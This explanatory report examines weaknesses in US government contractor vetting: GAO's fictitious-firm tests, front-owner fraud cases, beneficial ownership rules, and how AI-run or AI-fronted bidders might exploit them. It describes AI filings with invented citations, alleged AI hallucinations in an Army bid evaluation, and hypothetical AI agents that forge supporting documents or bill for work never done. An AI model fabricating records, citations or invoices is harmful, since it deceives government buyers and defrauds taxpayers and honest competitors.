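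That employee might not know anything was wrong. In a real Medicare fraud that GAO describes, a company collected $2.2 million for supplies it never delivered. Its secretary, the only employee not involved in the scheme, later told investigators that the office did no business and the owner was rarely there. An innocent employee can make a company look genuine during an inspection, but can also become a witness.

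### The fictitious agency that collected military equipment

GAO's 2017 test went further because the investigators left with goods. The Defense Logistics Agency, which also issues the CAGE codes that contractors need for registration, gives surplus military equipment to police and other law enforcement agencies. GAO ran the test because it had already found one illegitimate organization that had applied as a federal body and been approved for equipment, according to The Marshall Project's *How Fake Cops Got $1.2 Million in Real Weapons* (2017).

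The investigators invented a federal law enforcement agency, built it a website and emailed an application in late 2016. Officials asked for corrections and for the law that had created the agency. The investigators made up a provision and presented it as part of the US Code, which anyone can look up. Nobody from the program called or visited the agency. GAO's *DOD Excess Property* (2017) reports that the fake agency obtained more than 100 items with an estimated value of about $1.2 million, including night-vision goggles, simulated rifles and simulated pipe bombs. Some of the items were potentially lethal if modified.

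An investigator had to collect the equipment in person from three warehouses. Staff at two of them did not check his identification, and staff at one site gave him 51 infrared illuminators when he had approval for 48. The visits were the government's best chance to check a living person against the paperwork, although his credentials were false and a quick look at them might not have exposed him.

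The agency responded quickly, and by the end of April 2017 its officials had visited 13 participating federal agencies. It later required each participating agency to sign an agreement and have a senior executive appoint a coordinator, and it retrained warehouse staff to check identification. According to GAO, the agency's inspector general then ran seven probes of the new controls between December 2017 and March 2018 and judged the changes effective. This is better evidence that the problems were fixed than SBA could offer in 2010, although it comes from the agency's own inspector general.

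Later tests examined purchases of radioactive material. Starting in 2020, GAO set up five shell companies with websites, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) reports that investigators used shell companies and fraudulent licenses to buy material from two US vendors. The vendors were relying on a government document that the buyer had forged. Vetting does sometimes work. In an earlier test of the licensing process, GAO judged the commission's requirements effective in two of three cases, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Investigators Fool U.S. Nuke Agency Into Providing Material for ‘Dirty Bomb’*.

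### From invented firms to AI-run bidders

In the HUBZone, Medicare and surplus-equipment tests, officials approved 10 of 11 invented applicants. This is good evidence that a paper-based check can accept an organization with no real staff or business. The approval rate is a poor guide to how often this happens, because the samples were tiny and GAO tested programs that auditors or Congress already suspected of being weak. GAO did not try to estimate the extent of fraud in the HUBZone program.

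None of the fictitious firms won a contract, and GAO did not report that any had bid for one. SBA wrote in its approval letter that certification "does not guarantee contract awards". A certified firm would still have to bid successfully and pass the responsibility determination. But the HUBZone firms had already joined the contractor registry that preceded SAM.gov, because SBA required this before they applied. Registration now includes more outside checks, so the same firms might not be able to register today.

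People also planned every deception, forged the documents and decided how to answer awkward questions. The tests therefore do not show that an AI agent could do the same, but they do show which steps required someone to be physically present. Someone had to meet Medicare's inspector, and someone had to collect the military equipment. Investigators dealt with SBA through forms, faxes, email and other messages, and nothing in GAO's account suggests that SBA officials met an applicant. SBA's process required almost nothing but reading and writing, the kind of work AI agents do best.

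GAO's firms also differ from all three kinds of AI-run bidder because GAO invented their owners. A company with no owner could not have met the HUBZone ownership rule by reporting truthfully. To qualify, it would have had to invent an owner, as GAO did, or find someone to pose as one.

### When convincing paperwork costs almost nothing

SBA's rules require more now than they did in 2010. According to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, the majority owner must take responsibility for everything in the application, and an owner or officer must sign it. The firm must have a lease or deed for its principal office and conduct business there. SBA may ask for photographs or a live or virtual walk-through. It may also demand proof that each employee does work, such as timesheets, training records, messages assigning tasks, meeting notes and work samples.

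Most of that proof is text. In 2009 somebody had to make each document and keep them all consistent, so a long list could reasonably be expected to at least slow a fraudster down. Language models can now write plausible timesheets and meeting notes in minutes, and could do so for many applicants at once. A longer list might therefore burden honest firms more than dishonest ones. It would also give SBA's reviewers more to read, and in 2010 they were already struggling to keep track of what they had received.

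Familiar signs of forgery may also become less useful. In the Medicare test, investigators delayed sending one company's corrections because they were identical to the other company's and might have aroused suspicion. Reviewers will find less duplication if software writes each set of documents from scratch.

However easy it is to forge a payroll or tax return, doing so does not create matching wage reports in a state's files or a matching return at the IRS. SBA can compare a firm's documents with such records, since its rules allow independent research, but the rules also allow it to "rely solely upon the information submitted". SBA's staff may visit a firm's offices when they examine its eligibility, but the rules set no minimum number of visits. In 2010 officials said that, for lack of resources, they mainly visited certified firms that had won large HUBZone contracts.

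Cross-checking is still far from routine elsewhere in government. GAO's *Nine Ways Congress Can Combat Fraud in the Federal Government* (2026) urges Congress to stop programs from accepting applicants' own word about their identity and eligibility. It reports that only 4 percent of federal programs fully use Do Not Pay, a Treasury service that checks recipients against several databases before the government pays them. It also calls for wider access to the National Directory of New Hires, which holds employment and wage data on nearly every working American but which very few agencies may legally use. A search of that directory would probably have exposed the imaginary employees in GAO's HUBZone applications.

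Some of these checks would give confusing results for a firm run by AI. When GAO visited the supposed headquarters of a real HUBZone firm, it found a rented room above a dentist's office with a computer, a filing cabinet and no staff. Because the firm had 72 employees, the absence of staff was strong evidence against it. The Ohio woman's captioning business might look much the same on an ordinary working day, because her AI agents don't need office space.

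The HUBZone rules count only individuals as employees, so her agents would not help her qualify. The rules also define control to include day-to-day management, which she has handed to software. A truthful application might therefore fail even if she lived and worked in a HUBZone.

Visits and cross-checks would be most effective against an invented owner, who has no tax history and cannot meet an inspector. They would be less effective against the man in Nevada, who may have a real wage record and could show an inspector around the office.

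## People who front for hidden owners and hidden workers

People who cheat the government often use a real person's name, unlike GAO's undercover firms, which had imaginary owners. GAO's *Defense Procurement* (2019) reviews 32 cases in which defense contractors or subcontractors gave false information about their ownership or structure. In many of these cases, the person named on the paperwork did not run the business, which is the closest human equivalent to an AI running a company behind a human front.

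### Thirty-two cases of hidden ownership

GAO looked for cases decided or settled between 2012 and 2018. It searched announcements by prosecutors and military investigators, legal databases, news articles and its own bid protest decisions, then read the court filings or press releases. The sample therefore contains only frauds that had already been detected, and some cases ended in settlements rather than convictions. GAO could not estimate how common such fraud is, partly because the Pentagon had never assessed the risk across the department.

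| Scheme | Cases | Contract sums on record | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsely claiming to qualify for set-asides | 20 | About $734 million in 18 cases | A firm paid a disabled veteran to pose as its owner |
| Hiding ownership for profit | 7 | About $95 million in 5 cases | A contractor inflated prices through a subcontractor that its own owners controlled |
| Hiding a foreign manufacturer | 4 | About $9 million in 3 cases | A US shell company sold parts made abroad as American |
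| Getting around a debarment | 1 | $2.8 million | A banned supplier kept selling through three new companies |

The sums add up to about $840 million, but this is what firms won or received, not what was lost. In most of the set-aside cases some company did the work, which means much of the harm fell on eligible firms that did not get the contracts. GAO quantifies the government's loss in only two cases. One contractor's markups cost $48 million. Another, which had to collect competing bids for some purchases, made up the competitors' bids and cost the government at least $34.8 million.

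The figurehead owners often had little to do with the business. One disabled veteran was paid for the use of his name while working full-time for another company in a different state. Another was a receptionist at a separate firm, and a third looked after tools and plowed snow for the company that did the actual work. In one case, the man in charge kept naming a veteran as majority owner after the veteran died, and forged his signature.

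One contractor used a figurehead to win contracts from 1999 to 2013 under the SBA's 8(a) program, which reserves work for firms owned and controlled by disadvantaged individuals. The firm had to update the SBA every year, and it stayed in the program by filing false updates.

Some of the best evidence of who was in charge was in records that a contracting officer would not normally see. In a case about a $100 million contract, only the hidden owners could sign on the new firm's bank accounts. In another case, a man who was not a veteran listed himself as president and sole owner in company papers that never went to the government.

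The man in Nevada who rents out his name would fit on GAO's list, but investigators would have fewer people to ask about him. A witness said the paid veteran was rarely in the office and approved no business decisions. If AI agents did all the office work, there might be no colleague to notice that the owner was absent. Bank records would still show who could move the money, and the agents' logs, if kept, might show who instructed the agents.

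### A debarred supplier and 47 grounded fighters

GAO does not name the people in its cases, but its account of the debarred supplier matches the case of Paul Skiscim, president of the New York company Aerospec. Aerospec sold airplane parts to the Defense Department from 2003 until 2013, when the government debarred Skiscim and the company over defective parts. According to the Justice Department's *President of Long Island Aviation Parts Company Sentenced to 26 Months’ Imprisonment*, he kept bidding through shell companies, using the names of relatives and fictitious people to hide his involvement. The shell companies received more than $2.8 million. Skiscim pleaded guilty in 2016, and in 2017 a judge sentenced him to 26 months in prison and ordered him to pay $420,000 in restitution.

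Newsday reported that the Pentagon's criminal investigators uncovered the scheme, but neither GAO nor the Justice Department explains what first made them suspicious. It may have been the parts. According to Newsday, they were fasteners meant for aircraft including the B-52 bomber, and some delivered after the ban were defective or failed to meet specifications.

Exclusions are listed by name, so a search of the exclusion list would not have found Skiscim's relatives or people who did not exist. Identity proofing would now make an invented officer riskier to use, at least where an agency requires it, but a willing relative would pass. AI agents would mainly reduce a banned supplier's work, since they could handle bids and correspondence for several companies at once.

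The grounded fighters case matches that of Hannah Robert, who ran One Source USA from her home in New Jersey. An indictment from the Justice Department (2014) alleged that she and others sold Indian-made parts to the Pentagon as American-made. She owned and ran the Indian factory with a partner there.

This scheme came to light at least in part because parts in the wings of F-15 fighters failed, as the Pentagon disclosed in October 2012. One Source had sold the parts to another American company, which supplied the Pentagon. According to the Justice Department's *Former Owner Of Defense Contracting Businesses Sentenced To 57 Months In Prison*, Robert and her partner then gave that company misleading certificates and inspection reports that listed only the New Jersey address. The Pentagon grounded about 47 aircraft for inspection and repair, at an estimated cost of more than $150,000.

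Robert pleaded guilty to a different offense, conspiring to export military drawings without a license. She had passed thousands of them to her partner through the password-protected website of a church where she volunteered. The broken parts cost relatively little to deal with, but through the hidden factory someone abroad had also gained access to designs for submarine torpedo systems and attack helicopters.

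GAO's examples of how its 32 cases began include whistleblowers, defective parts, lawsuits involving contractors, and officials who realized they were receiving false information. None of its examples is a routine check of ownership. A fronted AI company would be harder to find in these ways, because a firm without employees has no staff to report it, and faulty captions are less noticeable than faulty wing parts.

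### A real identity and somebody else's work

A front can also stand in for a hidden worker. Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong, a US citizen from Maryland, worked in a nail salon. He told an FBI agent that a man calling himself William James had approached him through a video game app and offered him a "legal" way to make money (Gerut, 2025, *Nail salon employee pleads guilty after holding 13 remote IT jobs*). Vong would get jobs as a software developer, and James, who was in China, would do them.

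In January 2023, James sent a résumé in Vong's name to a Virginia technology company for a job open only to US citizens. It claimed a degree and 16 years of experience, neither of which Vong had. In March, Vong joined a video interview with the chief executive and held up his own driver's license and passport. The company hired him and assigned him to a contract with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which authorized him to receive a federal identity card.

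Vong then installed remote-access software on his work laptop so that James could use it from China. According to the Justice Department's *Maryland Man Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy to Commit Wire Fraud*, James did the work from March to July 2023 while the company paid Vong more than $28,000. Vong admitted that between 2021 and 2024 he obtained jobs in this way at at least 13 companies, which paid him more than $970,000 in total. Several of those companies also assigned him to work for other federal agencies.

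In December 2025 a judge sentenced Vong to 15 months in prison and three years of supervised release, according to the Justice Department's *Maryland Man Sentenced for Conspiracy to Commit Wire Fraud*. Prosecutors believe James was probably a North Korean earning money for the country's government.

The identity checks worked as designed, because the license, the passport and the face were all Vong's, but they could not show who would do the work. According to Gerut, the Virginia company learned that Vong might have a second job when it applied for a security clearance for him, and it fired him. The chief executive then showed Vong's picture to a senior developer who had earlier interviewed someone posing as Vong and taken a screenshot. The developer said the man in the picture was not the one he had interviewed, or the one who had been attending the team's daily video meetings.

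It therefore helped to compare Vong with records held elsewhere, and to compare the man who had shown his passport with the man who did the job. Neither is an identity check in the usual sense. Nobody made the second comparison until after Vong had left, though it was possible from the first day. Neither the Justice Department nor Gerut mentions any complaint about the quality of the code.

Vong would still have passed the passport check if an AI agent had done his work. Daily meetings would have been harder, although he could have attended them himself and read out the agent's answers. A captioning contract might involve no meetings, and it would probably require no identity card or clearance, so it would lack the check that first raised doubts about Vong.

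The Virginia case is legally different, however, because the company hired a particular person with particular qualifications, and the job required citizenship. An agency that buys captions usually hires a company and lets it decide whether people or software make them. Using software would be fraud only if the company had promised not to or had lied about who controlled it.

A scheme can also combine a front company with remote workers. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, describes a woman who from about 2019 used a US front company to help others, one of whom was already debarred, win contracts for military components. The parts came from Turkey. She used software that gave one of the conspirators remote control. She was sentenced to 15 months. If an AI agent replaced that conspirator, the arrangement would closely resemble an AI-run company operating behind a front.

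### Rules that ask who owns a contractor

Since November 2014, companies registering in SAM.gov have had to report their "immediate" owner and their "highest-level" owner. Both must be entities, so a company owned directly by one person has neither to report. In 2019, GAO found no requirement for bidders to name their beneficial owners.

The definition of an immediate owner depends on control, which can include shared managers, facilities or employees as well as stock ownership. If a hidden corporation ran the Nevada man's company through its AI agents, the company would probably have to report that corporation. If a hidden individual ran it, the company could truthfully leave the field blank. The AI agents would not count as owners because they are not legal entities.

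GAO's data suggest that companies often leave out relationships they should at least explain. GAO examined bids on about 2,700 defense solicitations from fiscal years 2015 to 2017 and found 16 bidders with signs of a link to another bidder on the same solicitation. Two of them shared an address, chief executive and management team but reported no ownership information. Another group of 11 bidders shared details GAO keeps confidential, and only two of those reported that one owned the other.

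One bidder with an apparent link to an excluded company won a contract. The Pentagon's contracting officials told GAO that they had not known about the unreported links. Shared details do not prove common ownership, and GAO thought the links probably had not raised prices, because other companies had also bid. But one person could use a set of AI agents to run several fronted companies and enter them all in the same competition, so comparing bidders' details may become more useful.

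Pentagon officials gave GAO several reasons for not verifying ownership on most contracts:

- Most states collected little ownership information when a company formed, and there was no national register to consult.
- Public records could be out of date, and a bidder that lost because of one might protest.
- The department had awarded more than 570,000 new contracts in fiscal year 2018, and its contracting officers were short of time and training.

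The officials also expected companies to resist further disclosure. But when GAO asked 16 contractors, most of the small ones thought naming their beneficial owners would add little or no burden. The two large, publicly traded companies were worried, understandably, since their shareholders are numerous and change constantly. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that disclosure would be easiest for small private firms, which are the most likely to be fronts.

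GAO recommended that the Pentagon include ownership in its assessment of fraud risks. GAO closed the recommendation as implemented after the department wrote guidance on the warning signs of hidden ownership and shared it with staff. The guidance may help an official who is already suspicious, but it does not require anyone to verify who owns a company.

The Pentagon proposed a stricter rule for large defense contracts on May 7, 2026. Congress had called for it in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020. According to the Federal Register notice, bidders for most contracts above $5 million would have to disclose any foreign ownership, control or influence, and give contact details for each beneficial owner. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency would review the answers, and a contracting officer could award a contract only to a bidder listed as eligible in the agency's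 system. The company would have to keep its answers up to date.

Comments closed on July 6, and the rule was still a proposal the following week. The Pentagon estimates that the rule could affect 37,740 companies, 57 percent of them small businesses. The law firm Latham & Watkins expects the agency's annual caseload to grow from roughly 2,000 reviews to 41,000. That may be too many to examine closely, because the agency's predecessor sometimes took one to two years to resolve ownership questions for companies seeking access to classified material.

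The rule would not cover the captioning company's $200,000 contract, which is far below the threshold. The rule also exempts commercial services unless a senior official decides that a contract poses a risk to national security.

Congress meant the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 to create the missing national register. The Act required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. It also called for a change to the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) that would require bidders with a duty to report to give the same information with bids above the simplified acquisition threshold.

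In March 2025 the Treasury exempted US companies and US persons from beneficial ownership reporting. Its *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced a final rule making the exemption permanent and said FinCEN would delete the information US persons had already supplied. The rule took effect on August 14, 2026, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues' *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. Foreign companies registered in the United States must still report their foreign owners. But the people behind a front might well use an American LLC, and a hidden owner abroad who did so would go unreported. The exemption also leaves the planned FAR change with almost no bidders to cover.

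The rollback may not last. On October 27, 2026, a group of states and the District of Columbia sued to overturn it, arguing that it exempts more than 99.9 percent of the companies Congress meant to cover (Singh 2026, *Trump administration sued over rollback of corporate ownership reporting rules*). Singh counts 21 states, while Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* counts 20. The states also want to stop the deletion of records, which matters to investigators because a court could restore the duty to report more easily than the lost records.

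In June, more than two dozen Republican attorneys general asked the Supreme Court to hear a constitutional challenge to the Act, according to Bloomberg Law's *GOP State Officials Urge High Court Corporate Disclosure Review* (2026). New York has its own disclosure law for LLCs, but it took effect with a narrower scope than its drafters had intended, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

Even the original Act relied on companies to report honestly. A fronted company could have named the man in Nevada, just as it does in SAM.gov. The filing would have helped later, when investigators could compare his name with bank and tax records and prosecutors could charge one more false statement.

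The United Kingdom does more than the United States to check identities. In November 2025, under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, it began requiring company directors and "people with significant control", roughly its term for beneficial owners, to verify who they are. Under the Procurement Act 2023, suppliers also use a central online platform to give public buyers details of the people connected with them, including those who control them. A British buyer therefore starts with verified names that an American contracting officer would lack. But verification would not have stopped Vong, who used his real identity, and it would not stop a British counterpart of the man in Nevada.

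### Who is the beneficial owner when AI runs the company?

All these rules assume that some human owns or controls every company. Knobel, in *When AI runs a company, who is the beneficial owner?*, asks what happens when that is no longer true. Andres Knobel researches beneficial ownership at the Tax Justice Network, a campaign group. He starts from the international standard, which defines the beneficial owner as the natural person who ultimately owns or controls a company, and considers four situations:

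1. A person controls the company but uses AI to invent the identity under which it is registered.
2. A person controls the company and uses AI to automate the process of setting it up.
3. A person or another company sets up the company but lets only AI control it.
4. AI both sets up the company and controls it.

Knobel thinks existing ideas can handle the first two, because a person is still in control. The same is true of two companies that own each other. The person who set them up probably still manages the bank accounts and signs the contracts, so that person is the beneficial owner.

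A company's beneficial owner is harder to identify when AI makes decisions that nobody can predict or control. Knobel distinguishes this from simple automation, such as a program that buys gold below a set price, where the person who wrote the instructions is still in control. A founder who only paid for an AI service might have no influence over what the company did, but the law could still treat the founder as the beneficial owner just for owning the company. If someone told an AI to make money and the AI formed a company by itself, however, that person might not own anything.

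He proposes a third test, under which anyone who benefits from the company, especially financially, would also count as a beneficial owner. Colombia already counts benefits such as the right to dividends. Registers would then need to collect information about bank accounts, dividends and other payments as well as passports. At least one human could be liable for harm the company caused.

The table applies the current rules and Knobel's test to two versions of the captioning company. In the fronted version, a hidden person controls the AI and takes the profits.

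| Rule | Fronted company | Ownerless company |
|---|---|---|
| SAM.gov ownership fields | Can truthfully be blank | Can truthfully be blank |
| Proposed defense rule, on a contract it covers | Would need a false answer to hide the controller | Has nobody to list, which should prompt questions |
| Corporate Transparency Act, as now applied | No report if formed in the US | No report if formed in the US |
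| UK identity checks | The front can pass as a director | Fails without a human director |
| Knobel's benefit test | Reaches the hidden person and the front | May reach nobody |

The benefit test works well for fronted companies. Skiscim kept his name off the paperwork but still received the money, and the same would probably be true of most people who hide behind an AI. The test would also cover the man in Nevada, because $500 a month is a benefit, and it would cover him even if nobody controlled the AI, as long as the company kept paying him. If that made him liable for what the company did, renting out his name would become a much worse deal.

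It is less useful against an ownerless company, such as the memberless LLC Bayern describes. Nobody has a right to the company's profits, which it could keep or spend on computing. The firm that sold it the computing would benefit in a sense, but so does every supplier, and a definition broad enough to include suppliers would make almost everyone a company pays a beneficial owner. Knobel expects people to go on using AI companies for their own gain. That is reasonable for most cases, but it assumes that every company has a human principal.

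A government buyer can decline to sign a contract with a company that has no beneficial owner, which is easier than a tax authority's task of working out whom to pursue. Buyers could require every bidder to name at least one natural person who owns or controls it, and reject any bidder that names no one. This rule would stop an ownerless company that told the truth, and it would cost small firms very little.

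Such a rule would not stop a bidder from giving a false name. To catch a front, an agency would still have to interview the bidder about who controls the money and the agents. Agencies could not do this for each of hundreds of thousands of contracts a year, but they could question a bidder that shares an address with a rival or an excluded firm, or whose named owner already has a full-time job elsewhere.

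## AI-written bids, protests and financial records

A bidder can name a real owner and still submit documents that the owner never read. Contracting officers know most small companies mainly through documents, and software can now write nearly all of them, including the bid, the protest if the bid loses, and the records supporting a claim for payment. In several recent disputes, officials noticed that nobody had checked a document, but they rarely established who or what had written it.

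### What bidding tools do

Commercial tools already find public contracts and draft bids under human supervision. *SAM.gov Guide* (Kazemekas, 2024), published on the website of GovDash's maker, describes how GovDash does this. Each morning the software searches SAM.gov, reads the documents attached to new notices, compares them with the customer's skills and past contracts, and makes a shortlist. It can also list what a bid must contain and draft the proposal. People choose which contracts to pursue and review every draft, and final submission still happens in the government's own systems.

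The human reviewer is part of the product's design, not a legal requirement. Some agencies take bids by email, which an agent can send, so a company with its own agents could leave the reviewer out. The FAR appears to have no general rule requiring bidders to disclose that AI wrote a proposal, although an agency could ask in a particular solicitation. So the Ohio woman who owns the captioning firm would not break a rule merely by sending a quotation her agents wrote.

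GovDash claims that its users find about 150 percent more suitable contracts each week than by searching manually. The figure comes from the company's own customer data, but even a much smaller increase would give officials more bids to read.

### Protests that cite invented decisions

The clearest evidence that people submit AI writing without reading it comes from bid protests, because anyone can look up the decisions a protester cites. Burr & Forman's *Gen-AI Misuse in Procurement Litigation*, a law firm's review of 2025, counts 31 filings with signs of misused AI across the tribunals that hear procurement disputes. These led to 20 decisions, 15 warnings and 2 sanctions. People without lawyers brought 19 of the 20 decided cases. The tribunals handle about 3,600 disputes a year, so 31 is a small share, but the true total is probably higher because GAO publishes only some of its decisions.

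The case that went furthest involved Oready, a small company in Las Vegas. It had protested the terms of a request for quotations from the Bureau of Indian Education, and on June 5, 2025, GAO warned it that three of its citations were fictitious or materially inaccurate. Oready filed three more protests later that month. GAO's *Oready, LLC* (2025) describes several kinds of false citation in them:

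- Some decisions did not exist, and GAO had never issued their file numbers.
- Others joined a real company's name to the file number of a different company's case.
- In one real decision, GAO had rejected a complaint about past performance, but Oready cited it as a successful protest about letters of intent.

GAO asked Oready to explain 15 citations. The company blamed clerical errors in manual research and did not admit to using AI. In September GAO dismissed all three protests as an abuse of its process. It stressed that it was punishing the company for repeatedly failing to check its citations, and that using AI was not wrong in itself.

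GAO questioned Oready in writing, and an AI agent could have written the replies. The sanction also had limited effect. Oready filed several more protests afterwards, according to Burr & Forman.

Most protesters have received a warning or less. *GAO Slams Contractor For Fake Citations In Protest* (Lyskawa, 2026) reports that GAO reprimanded a contractor in January for fake citations in its protest of a VA solicitation for surgical instrument repair. In June, a janitorial firm cited four decisions that GAO could not find, apologized and received no sanction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Janitor Firm Loses Protest of VA Procurement, Ducks AI Sanction* (2026).

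The JAAW Group's protest, which GAO dismissed in July 2026, was wrong about both the facts and the law. The company had tried to enter an Army competition for professional services contracts worth up to $50 billion. It claimed that the submission website had rejected its files because the Army's instructions for naming them conflicted. GAO's *The JAAW Group, LLC* (2026) compares the company's own screenshots with the instructions and finds no conflict. One file name misspelled the bidder's name and still contained the placeholder "XXXX". More than 1,300 other bidders submitted successfully. JAAW also cited one decision that did not exist and one that was irrelevant, but GAO only warned the company about these citations.

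Lawyers who use AI also file briefs with inaccurate citations. In *Huffman Construction, LLC* (Hamady, 2025), the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals struck out a brief whose lawyers had used AI. More than 70 percent of its citations were inaccurate, according to Burr & Forman. The Court of Federal Claims' rule that companies must use a lawyer therefore does not guarantee that a human has read their filings.

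Invented citations will probably become a less useful warning sign, because an agent with a web browser can look up each decision before it files. A protest with perfect citations may be just as unread as Oready's. Burr & Forman would require litigants to disclose any AI use and certify that they have verified their facts and citations. Disclosure alone would probably achieve little, because litigants admitted using AI in only three of the 20 decided cases and implausibly denied it in eight. Certification is more promising because it would make somebody responsible for the contents whether or not software wrote them.

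### Altered accounts in a payment dispute

Falsified financial records can cost the government far more than a bad protest. In August 2026 the Civilian Board of Contract Appeals sanctioned Venergy, a construction management company, over altered accounts in a dispute with the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA).

VA had terminated Venergy's contract, and the company appealed in October 2023. Venergy later claimed about $4.23 million for delays, while VA demanded about $1.84 million because Venergy had not finished on time, according to Washington Technology's *Contractor may have used AI to falsify payment dispute financial documents* (2026). During discovery, when each side hands over evidence, Venergy produced audited financial statements. VA's expert struggled to reconcile them with information the department already had.

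Someone had placed electronic white boxes over parts of the statements for 2020, 2022 and 2023, hiding lists of Venergy's contracts and what it had earned from them. Inside Government Contracts' *Discovery Fraud Comes at a Price* (2026) reports that the person had also changed figures and commentary. If nobody had noticed, the changes would have inflated the company's claim for head-office costs by more than $1.1 million and another overhead claim by more than $100,000.

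There is little evidence that AI was involved. Venergy's chief executive testified that a former employee who had helped produce the documents was a "proponent" of the AI chatbot Grok and would have had access to the executive's Adobe Acrobat account. The executive did not know whether the former employee had altered anything. Covering text with a white box is an ordinary PDF edit that does not require AI, and Inside Government Contracts does not mention AI in its summary of the decision.

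The board concluded that someone within Venergy had deliberately altered the records. It did not learn who, partly because the company had neither investigated nor contacted the former employee, which the board found "somewhat shocking". It dismissed the $4.23 million claim. Venergy could still contest the termination and VA could still pursue its $1.84 million, because the altered records were not relevant to those issues. The board also refused to hide the allegations, or VA's referral of the matter to its inspector general, from the public record.

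The board cannot decide fraud claims under the Contract Disputes Act, but it can punish a party that tampers with evidence. It could do so here without identifying the culprit, so the same sanction should work against an ownerless AI company seeking money from the agency.

Detection is harder. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, told Washington Technology that catching AI-driven fraud depends on whistleblowers or on something "so obviously bad that a human can detect it". The expert became suspicious by comparing the statements with other records, so the same check could have exposed a forgery that had the wrong numbers but no crude white boxes. VA had an advantage because it already held information about Venergy. An agency buying captions from a new company might have no records to compare with the company's statements.

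### When AI evaluates the bids

Agencies have also begun to use AI in their purchasing. *Did AI blow a $450M Army contract decision?* (Robles, 2026) reports that the Defense Department increasingly uses AI in "high-impact" bid evaluations. Under federal policy, AI is "high-impact" when its output is a main basis for consequential decisions.

Washington Technology's *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award* (2026) reports that Trax International filed a lawsuit in July 2026 after losing a contract to support the White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The Army chose Southwest Range Services, whose bid was worth roughly $450 million. Trax alleges that the Army used AI that hallucinated several times and made Trax's bid look weaker than its rival's. It wants the Court of Federal Claims to order a new evaluation. The Army declined to comment, so the public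 account comes mainly from Trax.

GAO had already denied Trax's protest in May. Federal News Network's *Lawsuit over Army's use of AI in contract award could increase transparency* reports that GAO treated a weakness wrongly assigned to Trax's proposal as a harmless error. GAO treats human mistakes the same way, since a protester normally has to show that an error could have changed the result. As a result, an agency does not always have to re-evaluate a bid that its AI assessed wrongly.

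A lawyer interviewed by Washington Technology expects more such protests but thinks misuse will be hard to prove if agencies do not report their AI as high-impact. Smalley argues in *Evaluating contract bids with AI?* (2026) that a win for Trax could cast doubt on other awards in which AI researched, evaluated or summarized bids. Smalley works for Seekr, a defense AI firm, and so has a commercial interest in how agencies respond.

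For competitively negotiated contracts, the FAR requires the official who picks the winner to exercise independent judgment and document the decision. PubKGroup's *The Government Is Evaluating Bids with LLMs* argues that an AI system's written explanation of its ratings, however long, would probably not satisfy this rule. Studies have found that a model's written reasoning does not necessarily match its final output. PubKGroup expects the first successful protest over AI evaluation to be based on missing documentation, which a losing bidder can prove more easily than a hallucination.

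If one software system writes a bid and another scores it, the official's signature may be the only human act before the award. An official with hundreds of bids to assess could easily sign without reading much, just as a busy owner could. If both systems ran on the same model, they might also miss the same problems, as the two agents in Project Vend may have done.

In these cases, people did most of their close reading after a dispute had begun. Agency lawyers checked Oready's citations, VA paid an expert to examine Venergy's accounts, and Trax searched its own evaluation for errors. The documents for a $200,000 captioning contract may never be read that closely, because a losing competitor might spend more on a protest than the work is worth.

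Agencies can bring people back into the evaluation by requiring bidders to name them. The requests for quotations that Oready protested required each bidder to name the therapist or psychologist who would do the work and to supply that person's résumé and contact details. Anyone not already working for the bidder had to sign a statement promising to join. Oready argued that such requirements restricted competition, and GAO dismissed the protests without deciding the point. A company run by AI could meet these requirements only by recruiting a real specialist, whom the agency could phone. The requirements would make less sense for captions, which software can produce without a specialist.

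### Who signs, and who "knows"?

The False Claims Act is the government's main civil law against contractors who obtain its money by deception. It covers anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment, causes someone else to submit one, or uses a false statement that matters to a claim. Liable parties generally pay three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. Private whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of what it recovers.

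A company that lies in a bid can become liable once it wins the contract and asks for payment. In a settlement announced by GSA OIG, the government alleged that a contractor had obtained work reserved for firms owned by disabled veterans and then knowingly subcontracted more of it than the rules allowed.

The standard forms for formal offers have a space for the name and title of the person authorized to sign. For many fixed-price contracts, the codified FAR also requires bidders to certify that they did not fix their prices with competitors. The person who signs the offer certifies either that they are responsible for its prices or that they have written authority to certify for the people who are. In the second case, the signer must name those people.

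The Ohio woman could probably still sign truthfully if AI agents worked out the price, as long as she reviewed it and adopted it as her own, but the Nevada man, who rents his name to a fronted company, could not. The certificate therefore tests human control better than an ordinary signature does, although the FAR does not require it for simplified purchases such as the captioning job.

Under the False Claims Act, a person acts knowingly if they actually know that information is false, deliberately avoid learning the truth, or recklessly disregard whether it is true. The government does not have to prove a specific intent to defraud. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court held that knowledge depends on what the defendant actually believed at the time, not on what a reasonable person might have believed. It left open whether someone can be reckless about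 an obvious risk they never noticed, which could be the position of an owner who trusts her AI agents completely.

A company's legal knowledge normally comes from its officers and employees. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), a federal appeals court refused to let the government prove knowledge by combining facts that different innocent employees each knew. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. On that view, an AI agent legally knows nothing, even if its logs show that it invented a figure. Delaware's draft law would presume that an AI agent intended its acts, but a federal court would not have to follow it.

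The government would therefore look for a person who knew the claim was false or had good reason to check. The table shows how the law applies to an invoice for captions that the company never made.

| Who let the invoice go out | Did anyone act knowingly? |
|---|---|
| The Ohio woman read it and knew the captions did not exist | Yes |
| She approved it unread, although her agents had overbilled before | Probably, through reckless disregard |
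| She approved it unread after a year without errors | Uncertain |
| The man in Nevada approved it unread in return for his fee | Probably, through deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard |
| The agents of an ownerless company sent it | Nobody at the company; possibly the founder, if they expected such invoices |

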